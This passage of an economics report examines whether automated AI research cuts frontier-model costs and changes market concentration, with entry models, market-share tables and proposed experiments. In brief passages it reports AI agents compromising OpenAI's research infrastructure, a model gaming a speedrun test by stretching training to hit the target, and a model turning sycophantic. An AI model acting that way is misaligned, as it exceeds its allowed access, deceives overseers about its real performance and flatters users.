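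The rise is weak evidence about production costs, since Google lost more than half its share but still makes frontier models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes the opposite case of Meta, which released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October but has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through. Meta's arrival as a frontier developer therefore barely changes the HHI. Patience also argues that open-weight models can set prices without winning market share, an effect that no index of revenue shares captures.

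The claim is that automation lets more developers produce a competitive model, so counting the developers that have one tests it more directly. The count depends on the cut-off. In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders by 93 days on the index used for the earlier lag estimates, so a three-month cut-off would exclude it by about two days. It would have qualified comfortably when Moonshot released it. Anyone using a count should choose at least two cut-offs in advance and report the result for each.

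### How many firms a market can support

In the simplest model of entry, customers spend a fixed total, *S*, and each firm pays an entry cost, *F*, before it can sell anything. The firms are identical and compete by choosing how much to sell. With *N* firms, each sells *S*/*N* and keeps a fraction 1/*N* of its sales after running costs, because margins shrink as rivals multiply. Its profit before the entry cost is therefore *S*/*N*². Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers *F*, so

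*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

Suppose customers spend $160 billion and entry costs $10 billion. *S*/*F* is 16, so the market supports four firms. Each sells $40 billion and keeps a quarter of it, which exactly pays for entry. If automation cuts the entry cost to $2.5 billion, *S*/*F* is 64 and the market supports eight firms. Each then sells $20 billion and keeps an eighth.

Because of the square root, smaller savings have little effect. The market supports a fifth firm only once *S*/*F* reaches 25, which requires the entry cost to fall by 36%. By the earlier estimates, making research labour 90% cheaper would cut research costs by 31% to 44%. Even if the whole entry cost fell by the same percentage, the market would gain at most one firm.

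The number of firms also depends on how strongly they compete on price. If firms with identical products undercut one another until the price covers only running costs, none can recover the cost of entry, and the market supports only one firm. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a paper on competition among AI developers, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought pricing was close to that point in November 2024. Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% in 2025 suggests that at least one leading developer has since moved away from that point.

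### When firms compete by spending on quality

In the simple model, entry has a fixed cost, like the cost of a factory. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that many industries work differently. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Sutton called sunk costs endogenous when firms choose how much to spend, as they do when they compete through research or advertising. In a larger market, a better product earns more revenue, so each firm spends more on quality and its rivals have to follow. The cost of competing therefore rises with the size of the market, and the number of firms may hardly grow.

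A small extension of the entry model makes this exact. Customers now choose the product with the most quality per dollar, and reaching quality *u* costs *c* × *u*<sup>β</sup>. The constant *c* is the general cost of research, which automation lowers. The exponent β measures how steeply costs rise, so a 1% better product costs about β% more. Each firm improves its product until another dollar of spending would bring in only another dollar of profit. Firms enter until profits just cover what they spend. The result is

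(*N* − 1)² ÷ *N* = β ÷ 2

The formula doesn't include the size of the market or the cost of research. At β = 4.5, the market supports four firms, since 3² ÷ 4 = 2.25, which is half of β.

| Change | Entry cost is a fixed fee | Firms compete on quality, β = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 firms spend $10 billion each | 4 firms spend $10 billion each |
| Research costs a quarter as much | 8 firms spend $2.5 billion each | 4 firms spend $10 billion each on models that are 36% better |
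| Customers spend four times as much | 8 firms spend $10 billion each | 4 firms spend $40 billion each on models that are 36% better |

When firms compete on quality, they spend the whole saving on better models, so the rebound is complete. Automation changes the number of firms only if it changes β, which rises as extra quality becomes harder to buy. If agents make extra quality easier to buy, β falls, and at about 2.7 only three firms remain. If β instead rises to 6.4, there is room for five. The effect on concentration therefore depends less on how cheap research becomes than on how much a developer gains by outspending its rivals.

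### Which model fits frontier AI

The market's growth since 2023 offers a rough test. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for generative AI in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year by August 2026. If the entry cost had stayed fixed, this growth of more than 60-fold should have multiplied the number of frontier developers by about eight.

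The actual increase was much smaller. An earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) found OpenAI and Google well ahead of everyone else in February 2024. By November, four developers had models of similar quality. Patience also names four developers at the frontier in October 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Spending grew with the market, as Sutton's argument predicts. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to You and Bye, then grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. Spending on computing grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, You estimates. That includes computing used to serve customers, which would rise with sales anyway. But Menlo Ventures estimates that model development alone costs $102.5 billion a year, or 58% of what businesses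 spend on using AI.

Customers also reward quality, as Anthropic's slower third quarter suggested. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, says the most powerful models get the great majority of business spending, though no company's lead is permanent.

The test is imperfect because the two market estimates come from different firms, three years is a short period, and investors may have paid for entry that revenue could not yet support. Even so, Sutton's model fits the frontier much better than the fixed fee does.

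The simple entry model works better behind the frontier. Once a translation is good enough, for example, customers won't pay much for a better one, so a firm gains little by outspending its rivals. Cheaper research can then bring in more firms. In the earlier version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra expected a tendency towards concentration among the most capable models and intense competition behind them.

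### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra begin with economies of scale. Training a model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular field is a smaller one, and answering another question costs little, so a developer with more customers has a lower average cost. It also benefits from economies of scope, because the same model can check code, plan a holiday and give health advice. New companies often have to pay a premium to hire researchers, who prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and strong colleagues.

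The market could also tip, as digital platform markets did. Many platforms entered and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors dominated. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, helped the survivors. Korinek and Vipra consider these effects much weaker in AI, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

But they identify a feedback loop that platforms lacked, in which a developer's better models speed up its research. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader can keep pulling further ahead.

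Korinek and Vipra's other concern is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that also makes models could deny computing power to rival developers, or favour its own model in its office software. They acknowledge that integration can also lower prices, because a single company adds one markup instead of two.

Some of the best evidence against tipping comes from Korinek and Vipra's own paper. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead when they circulated a first draft in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok models now belong to SpaceX, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, which is a demanding condition. They also say it is unclear whether the cost of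 competing or the expected profits will grow faster.

As for the feedback loop, the public scores show no clear sign yet that automation has left followers further behind.

### The case against a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of supplying a quantity, and *Q* = *Q*<sub>1</sub> + *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the total that customers want, the condition is

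*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*<sub>1</sub>) + *C*(*Q*<sub>2</sub>)

High training costs and low running costs seem to make frontier AI a natural monopoly, since a second developer has to pay for training again. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, that training costs little relative to demand. They use a speculative estimate of about $1 billion to train GPT-5, roughly $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models, and expected 2025 revenue of over $13 billion, which would be enough to cover training several times over.

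Fast followers strengthen the argument. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track falls that fast. A rival could build the same line a few years later for a fraction of the price, so the first company could not charge monopoly fares for long. They add that capability rises slowly with computing power, which corresponds to a high β in the quality model, so a developer with far less computing power can offer a model nearly as good.

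They also doubt that user data will entrench the leading companies. Reinforcement learning depends mainly on well-designed practice tasks, and too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. One of OpenAI's models became sycophantic this way. The products also differ, so some customers will pay for both ChatGPT and Claude.

The weakest part of the argument is the $1 billion figure, which covers one model's training. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and had costs of $34 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leaders' losses mostly to investment in research and growth, but a developer has to keep making much of that investment to stay at the frontier, so that spending is part of the cost of competing.

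The same problem affects a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and a profit margin of 1%. Their prices barely cover running costs, so little is left to pay for training. For the scenario to work, development spending would have to fall from more than half of what businesses now spend on AI to about 1% of revenue.

Followers also earn much less than their usage would suggest. 岳 reports that open-weight models' share of tokens in US companies rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

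Prices are the essay's best evidence. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, while its stronger successor GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August 2025. More recently, Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, Anthropic cut prices by 90% with its small model Haiku 5.5. The new price matched that of an OpenAI model, so the cut reflects competition among the leaders at least as much as pressure from followers.

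Goldstein and Salib probably have the stronger argument about monopoly, since several companies have held the lead and prices keep falling. Korinek and Vipra's expectation of concentration still holds at the frontier. A market with three or four leaders and many cheap followers fits both views. Goldstein and Salib suggest that this may be close to the best structure for innovation, because leaders earn enough to pay for research but have to keep improving to stay ahead.

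### The market in late 2026

The table gives revenue or usage shares for several definitions of the market. Where a source doesn't assign all of a market to specific firms, the HHI is given as a range or a minimum.

| Market and measure | Leading shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI revenue, mid-2026 (You and Bye) | Anthropic about 33%, OpenAI about 20% | At least 1,450 |
| Business spending on model APIs, 2026 (岳) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,100 |
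| US business spending on open-weight models, 2026 (岳) | Moonshot 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai 11%, Meta 7%, Alibaba 3% | About 4,100 |
| Business spending on coding tools, 2026 | Two companies 70% | At least 2,450 |
| Main agent platform at 162 companies, August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | About 1,800 to 2,400 |

The figure for coding tools comes from Rojas (2026), *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. The minimum index assumes that the two companies have equal market shares, but Rojas reports that one is far ahead, so the true index is higher.

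The last row shows how many companies named each platform as their main one for coordinating agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Anthropic leads in API spending but is well behind OpenAI and Google in this row. The survey weights small and large customers equally, which could explain part of the difference.

Spending on open-weight models is as concentrated as spending in the API market, even though open-weight models cost much less to produce. Anyone can download one and sell access to it, yet a single developer's models account for 61% of the spending. Low production costs can let many firms enter the market without bringing each of them many customers.

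The API and open-weight figures come originally from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on AI in business that draws on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies. Menlo invests in Anthropic. Anthropic also leads on other measures, though by less. Rike and Buchanan report third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

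Measuring use instead of revenue can change which models appear to lead the market. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the company's service, which gives customers access to models from dozens of developers. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its figures probably overstate how far open-weight models have spread elsewhere.

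The market leader changes often. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, 30 percentage points of which went through Microsoft. The index was about 4,800 if the two companies count as one seller and about 2,500 if they count separately. Anthropic was then too small to be listed separately in the data. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter on 30 November, for the first time that year. That was one day on one service, but it shows how quickly spending can move when switching is easy.

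Patience's count of four frontier developers is a minimum, since companies such as SpaceX may also belong on the list. A six-month cut-off on the earlier lag index adds Moonshot and Amazon, which raises the count to at least six.

Most of the recent entrants started behind the frontier. Rike and Buchanan describe Mistral's Large 4 and the first flagship model from the American company Reflection AI as comparable to the main Chinese models. The lag index is less favourable to Reflection. Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model on the index, so Reflection's model must trail the leaders by at least as much as Ergo does.

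Developers often leave the market without closing. In 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. A count of bankruptcies would not include these three exits. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for all three deals.

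A fall in demand could remove firms faster than cheaper research adds them. In the simple entry model, halving customers' spending reduces the number of firms from four to two. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals after a crash like those in the railway industry. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, finds that spending was still rising slowly in October, up 1.65% from September among US businesses that use Ramp, a spending-management company.

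### Concentration could move to suppliers

Even if more developers make competitive models, they may all depend on the same few suppliers of chips and data centres. In the earlier example of a $1.1 billion model, computing makes up about 73% of the cost. If research labour becomes 90% cheaper and nothing else changes, that share rises to about 96%, so a new developer's costs depend almost entirely on the price of computing.

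The chip market has been far more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, which gives an HHI of at least 9,604. That estimate is nearly three years old and leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and chip manufacturing look substantially more concentrated than models, but note that AMD, Intel and Google are challenging Nvidia. If those challengers fail, the main effect of many new developers entering the model market could be to increase Nvidia's sales.

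Cloud companies can gain in the same way, and some also make models or own shares in the developers they supply. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position against OpenAI.

Long computing contracts like Anthropic's also make entry harder, because new companies cannot use the capacity a leader has reserved and have to wait for suppliers to build more.

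Research agents could become the next bottleneck. A follower that automates its research with a leader's model has to buy from a competitor, which can set the price and forbid some uses. In the entry example, automation made room for eight firms by cutting the entry cost to $2.5 billion. If the leader charges each entrant another $5 billion for the agents, entry costs $7.5 billion. The market then still supports only four firms, even though the agents work just as well, because most of the saving goes to the leader.

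A leader can charge that much only if entrants have no good alternative. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI limits the price, and so do open-weight models that can do the same research. Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring that outsiders get quick access to the leaders' most capable tools. The market for coding tools is probably the closest existing one to a market for research agents, and two companies already hold 70% of it.

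## Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody has compared the full cost of producing the same model with and without automation. Tests on small tasks are weak evidence about frontier scale, company reports have no control group, and METR's assessment of Anthropic measured speed, not spending. Better evidence could come from rebuilding a model whose cost is known, randomised trials, sudden interruptions to research, and routine disclosure by developers.

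### Rebuilding a model of known cost

In a rebuild test, researchers choose a model whose recipe and cost are public, then produce an equally capable one in three ways on the same hardware: with last year's methods, with this year's published methods applied by people without agents, and with today's automated pipeline. The difference in cost between the second and third versions is the effect of automation. Comparing the automated pipeline only with last year's methods would mix that effect with a year of ordinary progress.

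The cost of each version is

total cost = final run + all experiments, including failures + agent tokens + people's time

*RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers, uses a simpler rule for cost, adding tokens at list price to GPU time at $2 per H100-hour. A rebuild test also has to count the cost of human checking. The agents in the Athanor campaign noticed when training data had the wrong format or length, but Zhou and colleagues found that the agents rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

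Leaving out the cost of experiments would distort the result even more. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. They cut the number of training steps in one branch of the contest from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% saving on a tiny model. At $3 an hour, the computing would cost $42,000.

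The researchers also have to fix the hardware and the target in advance. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which Willison quotes from Karpathy, includes the effect of cheaper hardware. METR (2026) cites Whitfill's estimate that training has become 707 times faster on the same hardware, and Gundlach's estimate that costs have fallen only about 75-fold.

If methods become three times as efficient each year, the manual version should need about a third of the computing that last year's methods need. Based on Ball's guesses about automation, optimists would expect the automated version to need 17% to 50% less computing than the manual one. Sceptics would expect the automated version to cost about as much as the manual one, or more, once experiments and checking are included.

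*Singularity-Bench* (2026) contains a small-scale pilot of such a test. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 competed against the human recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on the same machine. The agent's model predicted text better after about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of training, half as much as the human recipe used. It was smaller and was trained on less text with a newer optimiser, Muon. People invented Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, so some of the reduction in compute may be ordinary progress that a manual pipeline would also have achieved. The FLOP figure also excludes the compute used for the agent's search.

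The human recipe costs about $500 to run at the H100 speed and price assumed earlier. A more informative test might use final runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, at about $210,000 each. If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, all three versions together would cost about $6 million plus staff. The three would cost about $250 million at the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

The main weakness of an affordable rebuild is its small scale, which could make it undervalue methods that, like the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds the same pattern for new algorithms more generally.

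Agents may also do well on a test because they remember the answers from their training data. METR (2026) found that training data had contaminated its test when it started agents from an old NanoGPT record. This contamination matters much more for estimates of the frontier cost than for estimates of the catch-up cost. A follower benefits from whatever its agents already know, but nobody has published the methods that the next frontier model will need.

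Repeating the automated version with different agents would help show whether followers can get the same saving as leaders. Prime Intellect gave many models an old training recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap and the open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52%, but the comparison is loose because Fable 5 worked for nearly nine days and Kimi K3 for under four. A rebuild test would give both the same budget.

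### A randomised trial of research teams

A trial could test whether agents make it cheaper to discover improvements as well as to reproduce known ones. The organisers would randomly assign teams to work with or without research agents and give every team the same total budget. Teams without agents could use the money they saved on tokens for more people or chips. After three months, a neutral group would use each team's best recipe to train a model at a much larger scale and measure capability per dollar.

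*RSI Arena* (2026) already uses much of this design to compare agents. Each agent starts from the same 30-billion-parameter base model and gets 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. The organisers score the results on data the agents cannot see, and people compare the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. A trial of whether automation lowers costs would add human teams with the same budget.

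Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing to find out how much it limits them. A trial could vary both agents and computing:

| What agents do to a team's progress | What it implies about the elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| Raise it by a larger percentage when computing is plentiful | Below 1: labour is a poor replacement for experiments |
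| Raise it by the same percentage at both levels of computing | About 1 |
| Raise it by a larger percentage when computing is scarce | Above 1: labour replaces experiments easily |

This would help to decide between Whitfill and Wu's estimates of 2.58 and −0.10.

Optimists would expect teams with agents to make the same progress for clearly less money, and the advantage to persist in the larger training run. Sceptics would expect an early lead that fades as budgets grow. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, found this pattern when it compared the agents of 2024 with human experts on the same seven tasks and the same hardware. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. Today's agents are far better, but a trial with only one short time budget could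 still overstate their advantage.

A rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed on each side:

teams per side ≈ 16 × (typical variation between teams ÷ difference to detect)<sup>2</sup>

If equally good teams typically differ by 30%, a trial needs 36 teams per side to have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving, and nine per side to have the same chance of detecting a 40% saving. A budget of $500,000 per team would pay three junior researchers for three months and leave $275,000 for chips and tokens. At that budget, the larger trial would cost $36 million and the smaller one $9 million, not including the larger training runs.

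Recruiting people willing to work without AI may be harder than raising the money. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (METR 2026). METR began a second trial that August, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut the time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

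METR considers the second trial unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Assigning whole teams instead of single tasks would stop people from holding tasks back but would make recruitment even harder.

Organisers could avoid the problem by giving one side current agents and the other side last year's. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes comparing successive models this way and estimates that testing each new model on about 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000. It warns that developers train new models on the sort of task that is easy to test. The comparison also measures only what a year of better agents adds, not the total saving from automation. But that is close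 to what the optimistic claim predicts, since the claim is mostly about future agents.

### Sudden interruptions

A developer that suddenly loses its agents or some of its chips creates a natural experiment. Researchers can compare the affected teams with teams that carried on as usual:

effect = change in the affected teams − change in the unaffected teams

If the cost of each confirmed improvement rises by 50% in teams that lose their agents during an interruption and by 10% in other teams over the same months, the loss of agents accounts for about 40 percentage points of the increase. If agents save little, costs should change by similar amounts in both groups. The study requires almost nothing beyond good record-keeping, because the interruptions happen anyway. Its main weakness is that interruptions are usually short, so people may postpone work until their agents are available again.

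OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the best-documented case. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. On 7 August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

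The following week, other models took up about 85% of the computing that Astra-class models lost, as described earlier. Computing for Astra-class models was cut by 59.2%, while computing for the others rose by 17.2%. Together, these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in those workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

The episode is good evidence that researchers quickly find other uses for spare computing power, but much weaker evidence about cost. OpenAI would have had to pay for most of the chips anyway, so it had little to gain by leaving them idle. The figures also don't show whether the replacement work was as valuable. And the restrictions moved computing power between models, rather than taking agents away from one group of researchers and letting another keep them.

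The July period is even harder to interpret because most of the computing for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards. To learn about cost, outsiders would need separate data for affected and unaffected teams on OpenAI's spending and confirmed improvements for several months before and after the restrictions.

### Routine disclosure

Regular figures from developers would cover real frontier research, which no outside test can afford to do. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automation in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The most relevant to cost is the capital share of research spending:

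capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Computing's share of R&D spending should rise as AI takes over people's work. Companies could report this share easily, because they already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes. But the share can rise whether or not a model has become cheaper to produce. To illustrate, a simplified version of the earlier $1.1 billion example starts with $800 million of computing and $300 million of staff.

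| Change | Total cost | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 billion | 73% |
| Agents costing $100 million replace staff costing $100 million | $1.1 billion | 82% |
| Agents costing $100 million replace staff costing $200 million | $1.0 billion | 90% |
| The price of computing rises by 50% | $1.5 billion | 80% |

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the share can also rise because of larger training runs, changes in compute prices or waste. They recommend combining the share with a breakdown of how developers use their computing. They also suggest tracking how much less computing a given level of performance takes each year, a measure close to the fixed-capability cost.

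Judging the claim would require three further figures. The first is the compute used for experiments in developing each model, which would show whether agents reduce the need for experiments or lead to more of them. The second is spending on agents at internal cost, since list prices can be several times higher. The third is the cost of failed and abandoned runs, because a company that reports only successful runs will appear more efficient than it is. Company filings combine most of these costs into broader totals.

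Separating spending on agents from spending on experiments would also help to estimate the elasticity of substitution. In the earlier example, labour makes up 25% of research cost before its price falls by 90%. If people and agents both count as labour, the price drop reduces labour's share to about 10% at an elasticity of 0.5, leaves it at 25% at an elasticity of 1, and raises it to 77% at an elasticity of 2. This assumes that the price of computing stays the same and that developers choose the cheapest mix. The capital share doesn't show this pattern because it counts both agents and experiments as compute.

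Optimists would expect these figures to show the cost of a given capability falling faster than it did before labs used agents, and each model needing less compute for experiments. Sceptics would expect experiment compute to keep growing, with spending on agents added to it.

Companies would also need common definitions. Epoch AI's list of research tasks is a starting point, with a scale from 0 (people don't use AI) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement).

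Collecting the data would cost little, but companies have reasons to keep it secret and outsiders would struggle to verify it. Chan and colleagues rate the capital share as moderately sensitive and the compute breakdown as highly sensitive. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals, and that independent organisations help check the figures. A single total would hide the difference between leaders and followers, so governments would need to publish at least one for each group.

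### What would count for and against each premise

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation cuts the cost of research | The automated rebuild costs clearly less than the manual one, and teams with agents gain more capability per dollar | The saving disappears after counting searches and checking, or fails to carry over to a larger run |
| Research is a large part of a model's cost, and cheaper labour can reduce it | Experiments and staff still take most of the money, and experiment compute per model falls as developers use more agents | Final runs come to dominate the cost, or experiment compute per model rises along with the use of agents |
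| Developers do not spend the whole saving on going further | R&D budgets grow more slowly than before, even though developers could raise the money and obtain the chips to spend more | Budgets for each new frontier model keep growing as fast as before, and freed chips go straight into other research |
| The saving reaches followers | Agents that followers can rent or download save them at least as large a share of their costs as internal agents save leaders, and the capability gap narrows without a change in relative compute | Leaders' internal agents save them a larger share, or the capability gap widens while relative compute stays the same |

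Changes in the mix of tasks can distort comparisons based on this table. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and code. Each piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way, so the engineer starts writing more code. Productivity rises by 67% when calculated with the old mix of tasks and by 200% with the new one. The value of the engineer's work rises by 124%, so a company that measured only the new work would overstate the gain. A rebuild test avoids this problem by fixing the output in advance.

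Agents can also tune a program to the test. In METR's speedrun experiment, over a third of Opus 4.8's gain came from letting training continue past its planned end and stopping as soon as the model reached the target score. The contest's maintainer rejected the change as brittle. Hidden tests and a second training run with a different target both make this kind of tuning harder.

Growth in computing can make agents look more productive than they are, as may have happened when OpenAI ran a record number of experiments in August 2026. Only a comparison with equal budgets can separate the agents' contribution from the effect of added computing.

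Firms and contestants also choose what to publish. Public speedrun records list the ideas that worked, usually without the failed attempts or their cost. OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents succeeded at 30 of 100 tasks, failed at 35 and had unclear results on the other 35, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Developers could make their figures more credible by committing before a training run to publish a fixed set of costs afterward, whether or not the run succeeds.
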